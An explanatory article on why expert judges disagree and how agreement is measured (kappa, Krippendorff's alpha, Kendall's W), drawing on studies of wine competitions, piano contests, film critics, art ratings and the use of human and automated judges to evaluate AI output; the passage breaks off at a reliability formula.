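# Evaluating AI outputs where expert human judges persistently disagree

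## What does it mean to say that expert judges disagree?

In expert evaluation, people with professional skill in a field judge AI output in that field. For example, designers rate images and writers rate stories. This kind of work has no answer key, so the experts' verdicts serve as the standard. Developers use these verdicts to compare AI systems and, increasingly, to check other AI systems that rate output. But experts often give different verdicts on the same work.

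*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case of disagreement. Professional creatives scored an advertising image made by the model Flux-2-Pro from 1 to 5 on several scales. Their scores ranged from 2 to 5 for usability and from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One reviewer found the image "editorial and stylish", like luxury fashion photography, while another called it "super heavy" and thought it looked cheap. The reviewers' scores were close together for an image that a different model made from the same brief, and they were unanimous on how well it followed the brief.

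The scores on the first image could differ for several reasons. One reviewer may score everything harshly. Another may have been in a bad mood and would give a different score next week. Or two reviewers may have different tastes, which would persist however often they were asked. The word "disagree" covers all of these cases, but they call for different responses.

### Self-consistency and agreement

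Self-consistency is how closely one judge's repeated ratings of the same works match, while agreement is how closely different judges' ratings of those works match. In research on wine judging, *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) calls self-consistency "reliability" and agreement "consensus." Elsewhere, "reliability" often means agreement between people, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

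A judge can have one without the other. Take four imaginary judges who score the same four images on Monday and again on Friday:

| Judge | Day | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Monday | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 1 | Friday | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | Monday | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | Friday | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge 3 | Monday | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge 3 | Friday | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
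| Judge 4 | Monday | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge 4 | Friday | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Judges 1 and 2 are each perfectly self-consistent, but they rank the images in opposite orders. Judges 3 and 4 agree perfectly with each other on both days, but on the second day neither repeats any of their Monday scores. The second pattern is rare in practice, because something has to change both judges' scores in the same way at once, such as a new running order or a different screen.

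Without a common cause of that sort, inconsistency lowers agreement. Occasion noise, the variation in one judge's ratings of the same work from one time to the next, makes it hard for judges to match their own earlier scores, let alone anyone else's. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a study in which annotators gave numerical judgments of ambiguous photographs, with a repeat round five months later. Their ratings correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ratings and at about 0.67 with one another's. Two people with identical views and that much occasion noise would correlate at roughly 0.79, not 1, so only part of the disagreement between annotators reflects a lasting difference between them. Ashton found that judges also match themselves better than they match each other in wine judging and in all six other fields compared, which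 included medicine and meteorology.

Measuring self-consistency requires showing people the same work twice, and few AI studies do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on language data and found that it rarely reports self-consistency. In their own experiments on four labelling tasks, annotators contradicted their earlier answers about a quarter of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. These figures are rough because there were only 24 repeats per scale.

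### Scores, rankings and pairwise choices

Judges can express a verdict in three main forms, and the form affects how much disagreement a study can detect.

A score places a work on a scale, often from 1 to 5. It reflects both how good the judge thinks the work is and the judge's severity, a tendency to rate everything higher or lower than other judges do. A ranking puts several works in order, which removes the effect of severity, because a harsh judge and a generous one with the same preferences produce the same ranking. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the works are or how good they are overall, so four excellent web pages and four dreadful ones both yield a first place and a last place.

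In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two works side by side and picks one. Many people find this easier than assigning a number, but *n* works make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four works need six choices and twenty need 190. Hopkins and colleagues collected all six choices for each set of four outputs, along with the scores. Researchers commonly combine such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each work a strength *s* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. If half the designers always prefer one image and half always prefer the other, the model gives the two images equal strength, just as it would if every designer had tossed a coin.

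Researchers also can't tell why a judge made a choice unless they ask. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that generate graphic design still learn mainly from datasets with a single overall verdict per comparison. Two designers may pick different posters because one gave more weight to the lettering and the other to the colours, but a single verdict doesn't record this difference. For the *TASTE* dataset, designers instead compared AI-made designs on several dimensions.

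### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of works on which two judges give the same rating, but some matches happen by chance. Two judges who each mark nine works in ten "acceptable" at random will match about 82 percent of the time.

Correlation measures whether two judges' ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's version uses the ratings themselves and Spearman's uses their rank order. Neither shows whether one judge scores more severely than the other. A judge who gives four works 1, 2, 3 and 4 correlates perfectly with one who gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, although the two never give the same work the same score.

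Cohen's kappa adjusts the rate at which two judges' ratings match for the matches expected by chance. It is calculated as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each judge gave the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, and found that 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. By the formula, chance alone would have produced about 71 percent agreement.

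Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa bases expected agreement on each judge's own rating habits. If one judge uses "good" far more often than the other, the expected share of matches drops, so a systematic difference between the two can raise kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which bases expected agreement on everyone's pooled ratings. Alpha also works with any number of judges, missing ratings, and ordered scales as well as plain categories.

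Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the ratings match no better than ratings drawn at random from the common pool. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two judges, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories. Suppose that 1 means "usable" and 0 means "not usable". The ten items then fall into four groups:

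| | Owen gives 1 | Owen gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg gives 1 | Item 2 | Item 9 |
| Meg gives 0 | Items 1, 3 and 6 | Items 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 |

Meg and Owen differ on items 1, 3, 6 and 9, so observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.4. Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 20 ratings, drawn at random, differ. With 14 zeros and 6 ones, that chance is 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, so matching on six items out of ten is barely better than chance.

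On an ordered scale, alpha treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5, which can change the result considerably. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the points into account and 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were by only one point.

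Alpha can also be low when raters mostly agree, if their ratings barely vary. Suppose Meg calls only item 2 usable and Owen only item 9. They now agree on eight items instead of six. But the hat holds 18 zeros and 2 ones, so expected disagreement falls to 0.189, below the observed 0.2, and alpha is −0.06. Kappa has the same property. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for two sets of ratings on one quality scale, even though the ratings matched exactly in 78.6 percent of cases and never differed by more than one point.

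Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. Krippendorff considers a value near zero correct, since judges who give almost everything the same rating have not shown that they can tell the items apart. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats low values under lopsided ratings as a possible artefact and reports raw percentage agreement alongside alpha and kappa. Reporting both kinds of measure seems safer for creative work. Designers with the same tastes could produce a very low alpha when rating ten equally competent images, and the coefficient alone would not show that their tastes match.

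Kendall's W measures how closely several judges' rankings agree. It adds up the ranks that each work received and compares the spread of those totals with the widest spread possible, which occurs when all the judges give the same order. W runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated rankings do not usually produce 0. When there are no ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of judges equals (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of judges. So five judges with unrelated preferences will score about 0.2, and a W of 0.35, which looks moderate, means an average correlation of only 0.19.

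### When disagreement persists

Some disagreement goes away once its cause is resolved. For example, the judges may have understood the instructions differently, or one may have missed a flaw that another noticed. Disagreement is persistent when it survives clear instructions, training and discussion, and the judges still differ in the same way after rating the outputs again.

Experts sometimes agree. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), several raters scored critiques of arguments without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed them. Their final ratings were close to the panel's average. Raters may have deferred to one another during the discussion, which would overstate their agreement, but their initial ratings were already close to the final average.

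Training does not always bring raters into close agreement. Expert raters in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, in which raters align their use of a scale, kappa between them was still only 0.45 to 0.64.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement and uses interviews with the experts to explore why. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health problems, on eight scales with every point described in writing. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Even so, only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the replies.

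The lowest agreement was on a scale for whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist rated 332 of the 360 replies at 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. According to the interviews, the stricter rater gave high marks only when the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Each rater applied a different standard, and the written descriptions did not establish which was right.

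Alpha on this scale was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high where others scored low. A difference in severity could also produce a negative value without any such reversal. If one judge gives only 4s and another only 2s, alpha is close to −1, even though neither has ranked any reply above another. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so the study did not test whether they would give the same ratings again, which is one condition for persistent disagreement. Occasion noise is an unlikely explanation for such a regular pattern on this scale, but it may account for part of the disagreement on the other seven.

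### Automated judges and pooled labels

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an automated judge, an AI model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. Researchers often call it an LLM judge because it is usually a large language model. It receives the output and instructions, which may include the same scale a human would use, and returns a score or a choice. Self-consistency matters for automated judges too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) studies how they contradict their own earlier ratings.

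To check an automated judge, researchers compare its ratings with human ones. If several people rated each item, researchers usually first combine their ratings into a pooled label, a single value such as a mean, median or majority vote. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe this as common practice in software engineering, where researchers treat the median or mean as the ground truth, or correct answer, and calculate alpha or Spearman's correlation between it and the automated judge's ratings. Research on mental health uses the same design. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgments with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and found kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56.

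Agreement with an average of several judges' ratings is not directly comparable with agreement between two people, because averaging removes some of the individual variation that makes human judges disagree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, two experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on one scale, while two automated judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average.

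## How consistent are expert wine judges?

Wine researchers often test whether judges rate the same wine consistently, because they can pour one bottle into several unmarked glasses and include these in a longer tasting. Wineries also enter the same wine in many contests, so researchers can compare the verdicts of separate groups of experts. Those verdicts affect prices, and De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, cite a finding that medal winners at French contests sell at a 13 percent premium.

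### One bottle, three glasses

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who taught oceanography and statistics, owned a small winery in California. Hodgson began to study wine contests after the winery's wines won at some and got nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

The first study, *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008), tested individual judges at the California State Fair's contest from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges each year. Each panel of four judges tasted a series of 30 wines. The series included hidden triplicates, meaning three glasses from the same bottle.

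About 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for a repeated wine within a single medal group, such as silver. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges gave the repeated wine the same medal on about 18 percent of occasions. This figure counts occasions rather than judges, so it includes matches by judges who were inconsistent at other times.

Medal categories can make small changes in score look large. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) gives the thresholds that the International Organisation of Vine and Wine prescribes: 80 points for bronze, 85 for silver and 90 for gold. A judge who scores the same wine 89, 90 and 91 is very consistent but still moves it from silver to gold. Such a small change can't explain a jump from bronze to gold, which takes at least six points if judges use whole numbers.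 Six points is a big gap in wine judging. At the 2022 Citadelles du Vin contest in France, which De Nicolò and Dubois analysed, the juries' average scores had a standard deviation between three and four points.

Some of this variation comes from outside the judge's mind. Bodington notes that glasses from the same bottle can get different ratings because of temperature, contact with air, a tired palate or the taste of the previous wine. Some judges say they are tempted to score a dry, acidic wine highly after several sweeter, more alcoholic ones because it is refreshing. Expertise may not protect against such effects. Bodington cites an experiment in which people who knew a lot about wine were more prone than novices to favour wines at the start or end of a sequence. Occasion noise therefore includes the circumstances of a tasting as well as the judge's mood and attention. Organisers who want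 to award medals fairly have to deal with both, but only the variation from mood and attention reveals much about the judge's skill.

Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This may be because experts learn to recognise defects, which are present each time they taste the wine. The medal system could also produce part of the effect, because "no award" covers every score below bronze. With the thresholds above, scores of 62, 70 and 78 all result in no award despite a 16-point range, while scores of 84, 86 and 91 earn three different medals within a seven-point range. The finding concerns each judge's repeated ratings, so it doesn't show on its own that different judges dislike the same wines.

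The number of these judges who count as experts depends on the consistency required. In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson suggested requiring a weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's repeated scores. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large mismatches more than small ones. Fewer than 30 percent of the judges would have met this threshold, both at the State Fair and in a larger Australian study that had reached a more favourable conclusion.

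### Duplicate wines in Australia

*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) uses scores collected from 571 tasters over 15 years. The tasters were attending an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute, and three quarters of them were winemakers. They rated wines for overall quality on a 20-point scale and could weigh aroma, flavour and other qualities however they liked. They knew the course was assessing their judging, but they didn't know which wines were duplicates.

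Gawel and Godden measured self-consistency by calculating the correlation between each taster's first and second scores, the size of the difference between them, and how often both fell in the same quality category. These measures can give different results for the same taster because a correlation ignores a uniform shift in scores.

The correlation was statistically significant for two thirds of the tasters with red wines, but for only half with whites. By the second measure, most tasters were consistent, and agreement between categories ranged from moderate to very high. The first result looks worse partly because it comes from a pass-or-fail test. If a taster rates only a few duplicates, a real but modest correlation may not reach significance, so failing the test doesn't mean the taster was guessing.

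Close scores would prove little if the tasters had given nearly every wine the same mark. To check this, Gawel and Godden compared how much a taster's scores varied when scoring the same wine with how much they varied across wines. Most tasters gave different wines widely different scores, so their consistency didn't come from staying in the middle of the scale.

Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters may have been more self-consistent with reds because they used colour as a sign of quality. Deeper colour tends to go with more flavour, and colour is easy to judge the same way twice. If this explanation is right, some of the tasters' self-consistency came from relying on a visible cue, and would have been there even if they were no better at tasting reds than whites. Similarly, someone judging AI-written stories could become more self-consistent by giving higher marks to longer ones.

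Combining the scores of three tasters made ratings of red wines more consistent, though the improvement was less clear for whites. The researchers saw this as support for the small panels that Australian wine shows use. They found no systematic change in tasters' performance over the 15 years.

AWRI (2008) reports that individual tasters varied widely, and describes a source of lasting disagreement called "cellar palate", in which winemakers get used to the wines they taste regularly, including their faults. For example, a winemaker who often tastes wine with a little "Brett", an off-flavour from the yeast *Brettanomyces*, may stop noticing it, while a colleague notices it immediately. Each could give the wine the same score at every tasting and still disagree with the other.

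### Wine judges and other professionals

Ashton's 2012 review of wine judging found a mean correlation of 0.50 between a judge's own repeated ratings and 0.34 between different judges. If judges disagreed only because each one's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, the correlation between judges would also be about 0.50, so the lower figure may partly reflect real differences in taste. Wine judges generally did worse on both measures than people in the six other professions Ashton compared.

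Weather forecasting, one of the six, is a hard standard to meet because forecasters find out every day whether they were right and can learn from their mistakes. A wine judge who gives a gold medal never finds out whether it was correct. Doctors sometimes have to wait, but later tests can often confirm a diagnosis. Drinking-water tasters would be a fairer comparison, because they also rely on smell and taste and have no later event to check their scores against. Contest wines may also vary less in quality than the cases other professionals judge, and a narrower range lowers correlations even when judges are just as precise.

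Most wine judges do better than chance. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) examined the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines at a commercial competition, using multiple correlation to measure how well other judges' ratings of the same wines predicted each judge's own. The correlation was strong and positive for most judges, but about 10 percent gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random ones.

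The data came from the 2019 California State Fair, the contest where Hodgson had tested judges more than a decade earlier. Bodington's later paper shows that correlations between pairs of judges there were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Two judges whose scores correlate at 0.5 share some view of which wines are better, but one judge's scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. Correlations at this level are compatible with Hodgson's results, because they can occur even when a judge gives the same wine a silver and then a bronze.

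Bodington's test also measures agreement with colleagues, not self-consistency, so a judge with steady but unusual tastes could be among the 10 percent who look random. Some agreement may also come from shared conditions. If the judges on a panel taste the wines in the same order, they may all favour a wine that follows something unpleasant. The State Fair's forms also list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, so judges with the same expectations may give similar scores for reasons other than taste.

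Published critics seem to agree with each other more than contest judges do. Ashton (2013), in *Is There Consensus Among Wine Quality Ratings of Prominent Critics?*, compared six prominent critics' ratings of red Bordeaux from seven consecutive vintages and found that they agreed more than contest judges do on average. The difference isn't always large. *The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics* (2017) reports a mean correlation of 0.435 between four critics who rated the same 258 premium wines. That is above Ashton's average of 0.34 for wine judges but well within the range Bodington found at the State Fair.

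Critics may agree more because they are better tasters, but they may also know more about what they are tasting. Critics who can see the label all know the producer's reputation, and such knowledge can change scores considerably. In an experiment by Ashton that Bodington describes, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they were from California, and Californian wines lower when told they were from New Jersey. Higher agreement among critics is therefore weaker evidence of shared taste unless they rated the wines blind.

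### Thirteen contests

In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) next asked whether different contests reward the same wines, using results for more than 4,000 wines. Wineries had entered 2,440 of these in more than three contests, and 1,142 of them (47 percent) won at least one gold medal. Of those gold winners, 957 (84 percent) received no award in at least one other contest.

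The last figure, 84 percent, counts gold winners that received no award in at least one other competition, so it would include a wine with three golds, a silver and one failure. People often misread it as meaning that most gold winners failed everywhere else. The wine blog Dr. Vino, in *Medallurgy*, reported that 84 percent of gold winners "win no further medal at another competition," and *Research questions wine judging* (2009), a trade press article, reported that they "won nothing in other competitions." Hodgson's conclusions, as quoted by Ginsburgh and Zang (2013) in *Ranking wines using the Shapley value*, are worded more carefully, with a gold winner very likely to have received no award "at another" contest.

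Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that about 75 percent of wines that won gold and were entered in five contests had won no award in at least one of the other four. This figure would be compatible with judges who usually recognise a good wine. If a good wine has a 70 percent chance of winning some award at each contest, it has a 76 percent chance of missing out at least once in four more contests, since 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

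Better evidence is whether contests tend to favour the same wines, and the mean correlation between their results was only 0.11. Hodgson also counted the golds each wine won and concluded that winning gold at one contest was statistically independent of winning it at another.

The 375 wines entered in exactly five contests offer a simple check. They won 132 golds in 1,875 entries, a rate of 7.04 percent. If every entry had that same chance of gold, the probability of a wine winning at least one would be 1 − 0.9296⁵, or about 31 percent, which comes to 115 wines. The expected figures in this table are a new calculation from Hodgson's counts, not Hodgson's own:

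| Golds won in five contests | Actual number of wines | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 106 | 115 |
| At least two | 20 | 16 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

The first two rows are close to what chance would produce, but the third is not. If every entry had the same chance of winning gold, six or more triple winners would turn up less than once in 500 tries. A few wines may have been good enough to impress several panels. Some wineries may also have picked contests that gave gold more often, which would produce repeat winners even if the judges couldn't tell the wines apart. Either way, a gold medal from one of these contests was a poor guide to whether the wine would win gold at the next.

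Inconsistent judges can't easily explain all of the disagreement between contests. Contests use panels, and averaging several scores removes some of the noise in each one. If individual judges' scores correlate at 0.34, as in Ashton's review, a standard formula for averages gives an expected correlation of about 0.67 between the mean scores of two separate four-judge panels, far above the 0.11 found between contests. One possible reason, which Hodgson mentioned to the Los Angeles Times, is that wineries may send different samples to different contests. Another is that the contests themselves differ.

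De Nicolò and Dubois compared the rules of five leading international contests. These aren't the contests that Hodgson studied, but they illustrate the problem:

| Contest | Share of entries that win a medal | Medal for a score of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | Silver |
| International Wine Challenge | 71% | Silver |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | Gold |
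| Mundus Vini | 30% | Gold |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | Gold |

Two panels could give a wine the same score and still award it different medals. Medal names also differ between competitions. Gold is the highest award at the International Wine & Spirit Competition, while Mundus Vini and the Concours Mondial de Bruxelles have a "grand gold" above it.

Luck also affects the results within a single contest. At the Citadelles du Vin, nine juries of five judges rated 124 dry white wines between them. De Nicolò and Dubois adjusted the scores for how severely each judge marked and how widely each spread their marks, then compared the top quarter of wines before and after. Eight of the 31 winners lost their places. The adjustment treats every jury as if it had received equally good wines, so it may have removed some real differences in quality as well as differences between judges. De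 Nicolò and Dubois also found that two wines' average scores had to differ by about two points, on average, for the difference to be statistically significant. A rule that gives a medal at 90 but not at 89 therefore separates wines that the judges hadn't reliably told apart.

Contest organisers didn't accept Hodgson's conclusion. Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, told the Los Angeles Times that "the conclusion that everything is just chance is hogwash" and said the contest chose winemakers and others skilled at judging quality. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, wasn't surprised by the results. Heymann thinks contest judges lack the training in sensory perception needed to give repeatable verdicts.

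Joe Roberts, a wine educator and blogger, objected more specifically that contests differ in how well they are run and how skilled their judges are, so a meaningful gold medal from a good contest can look random once a researcher pools it with results from all the others. Hodgson's average of 0.11 can't rule this out, because an average over many pairs of contests may include a few pairs that agree well. But Roberts also said that consumers had no way of telling whether one contest's award was better than another's.

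## Do experts agree more about music, art, film and writing?

Published figures for agreement among experts in the arts vary widely. Film critics agree about as closely as wine judges, whose ratings correlate at only 0.34 on average in Ashton's review, even though a critic can watch a film again and a wine judge's palate tires. Panels rating poems and stories often reach reliabilities above 0.9, but much of that gap comes from how researchers calculate the figures.

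### Music

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium, one of the most demanding piano contests in the world, attracts about 85 pianists every four years. Twelve reach the final, where two play each evening for six evenings. The organisers draw the order of appearance at random before the first round and keep it throughout, so a pianist's place in the order is unrelated to talent. If the jury responded only to the playing, performing on a particular evening would give a pianist no advantage.

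Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that the day did affect the ranking. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, give the counts for all 132 piano finalists in eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991:

| Final rank | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
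| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9–12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Only 16 of the 66 pianists who played in the first three days finished in the top four, compared with 28 of the 66 who played in the last three. The effect was much weaker in the violin contest. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) also found strong evidence of bias in the piano and violin rankings from 1956 to 1999. It found that playing second in an evening improved a finalist's chances.

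The cause may be an unusual feature of the final, in which each pianist has one week to learn a concerto written for the occasion. The jury doesn't know the piece either, and *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2002) suggests that the judges become less severe as they get used to it. They have to enter their marks each evening, so they can't raise an early mark once they know the concerto better.

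These studies show an error that a whole jury can share, though none of them compares one juror's marks with another's. If every juror is too hard on the opening pianist, their marks will still match, so measuring agreement won't reveal the mistake.

Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, concludes that the jury probably doesn't rank the finalists by talent, but the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In the table above, the day of the performance accounts for only a small part of the variation in rank, and differences in playing could account for much of the rest. The finalists are also the best of about 85 entrants, so they may be close enough in ability for a small advantage to change the order.

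Ginsburgh and van Ours used the random draw to test whether a high rank helps a pianist's career. Highly ranked pianists are more successful afterwards, but they may be better pianists. A good slot in the draw improves a pianist's rank without improving the playing, so any extra success that comes with a good slot should be due to the rank. Ginsburgh reports that, by this method, each higher place added about 2.4 points, out of a possible 48, to the ratings that twelve music critics later gave the finalists. The calculation also relies on the pianists' gender, which is a weakness because gender could affect a career in other ways. If the estimate is right, the critics agreed with the jury partly because of its earlier verdict, so their opinions were not independent of the jury's.

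### Film

Pascal Wallisch and Jake Whritner compared film critics with ordinary viewers. According to *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), New York University's summary of the study, participants rated films they had already seen, and the researchers collected reviews of the same films from 42 critics and rating sites. Sloat reports a sample of 3,204 people and 209 films in *Why Rotten Tomatoes Scores and Critics Reviews of Movies Clash*.

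Wallisch reports in The Creativity Post's *Predicting Movie Taste* that movie ratings from two viewers correlated at 0.26 on average, and ratings from two critics at 0.39. A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a typical difference of 1.25 stars on a scale from 0 to 4. The critics' correlation falls between Ashton's average for wine judges and the figure for the four Australian wine critics.

Critics agreed more with each other, but on average a critic's ratings matched a viewer's no better than those of another viewer picked at random. This was true even of Roger Ebert, one of the best-known American critics. Sloat reports that the researchers considered two explanations. Critics may have learned the same ideas about what makes a good film, or they may think only certain qualities make a film art. Either would give critics a standard that they share with each other but not with audiences.

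This doesn't make the critics wrong, because, as Wallisch points out, most critics see their job as explaining what makes a film good, while the public mainly wants to know what to watch. The comparison may also exaggerate how much more critics agree with each other than viewers do. Viewers mostly choose films they expect to like, so their ratings may cover a narrower range, which would lower the correlation between viewers' ratings.

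Average ratings predicted viewers' tastes better than individuals did. Scores on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), which combines ratings from the public, correlated at 0.49 with an individual viewer's ratings. If every pair of viewers correlates at *r*, the average of a very large crowd should correlate with one viewer at √*r*. With *r* at 0.26, that is 0.51, almost exactly the correlation observed. Adding more voters can't raise it above about 0.51, because the rest of each viewer's rating comes from personal taste and occasion noise.

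Combining more opinions also doesn't help much if they come from a different group than the one whose tastes are being predicted. Rotten Tomatoes scores, which combine critics' reviews, correlated at 0.55 with an individual critic's ratings but only 0.33 with an individual viewer's.

Critics also rate films more harshly than audiences do. *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way* (Jarrett, 2009) describes research by Jonathan Plucker and colleagues in which professional critics gave films the lowest ratings, students gave the highest, and amateur critics fell in between. But harshness alone can't explain why critics' ratings correlate so weakly with viewers'.

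### Visual art

Disagreement about art may reflect disagreement about beauty in general, or it may be particular to art. To investigate this, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, measured preferences for images of faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, building interiors and artworks. The participants were ordinary observers, not art experts. They rated how pleasing the images were in one task, and in another they could press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen longer, which showed how much effort they would make to keep looking at it (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018).

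In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, next most about landscapes, and very little about architecture or artworks.

In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues tested whether people agree less about buildings and art because they judge them more erratically. The same participants judged landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed with one another more about the landscapes, but their individual judgments were equally consistent for both. The lower agreement about buildings therefore seems to reflect lasting differences between people.

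Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because both matter for everyday behaviour in much the same way for everyone. Few people have to act on the features of a painting or a façade, so reactions to these depend more on individual experience. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, but a genetic study offers some support. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reports that people differ in how typical their taste in abstract images is, and that these differences appear to come entirely from their environment.

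In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. Different women's ratings correlated at 0.48 to 0.58 for faces but only about 0.2 for artworks. Each woman's own two sets of ratings correlated much more strongly, averaging 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for artworks. The low agreement about art is unlikely to come from a narrow choice of pictures, because the researchers deliberately included both works that people had liked in a preliminary study and works they had disliked.

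Half of the women rated according to their own taste, and the other half according to what they thought other people would like. For faces, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, so the second group predicted the first group's preferences very well. For abstract art, the correlation was 0.64. Asking judges to predict other people's preferences instead of giving their own may therefore work less well for art.

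The women in this study knew little about art, so experts might agree more. *Warm, lively, rough?* tested this by having people rate the effects of artworks using terms common in writing about art. They agreed on whether whole artworks were warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light, but not on most other terms. People who knew more about art agreed no more than the rest. These terms describe a picture's effects, not its quality, so experts could still agree more about quality. But experts who perceive different effects in the same painting have less of a shared basis for judging it.

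### Writing

Researchers who study creativity often measure it with the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts rate the creativity of a set of works, such as poems, stories or collages, without a rubric and without knowing each other's ratings. Amabile designed the technique for works made for the same assignment, but later researchers extended it to works made for different ones.

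Reported agreement is high. Amabile had teachers, poets and graduate students in creative writing judge haiku and stories, and found reliabilities from 0.77 to 0.91. Later studies of many kinds of work by children and adults typically report figures above 0.70, and often in the 0.90s. In other studies, such as Paul Diederich's study of college students' essays, readers of the same writing have disagreed widely. The judges behind the high figures had no rubric, which makes their agreement more surprising, because the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had detailed written scales and still disagreed.

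One reason for the gap is that the high figures usually describe a panel's average, not an individual judge. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha. It estimates how closely the panel's average ratings would match those of another, similar panel. If two judges' ratings correlate at *r* on average, the reliability *R* of the average of *k* judges is:

*R* = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

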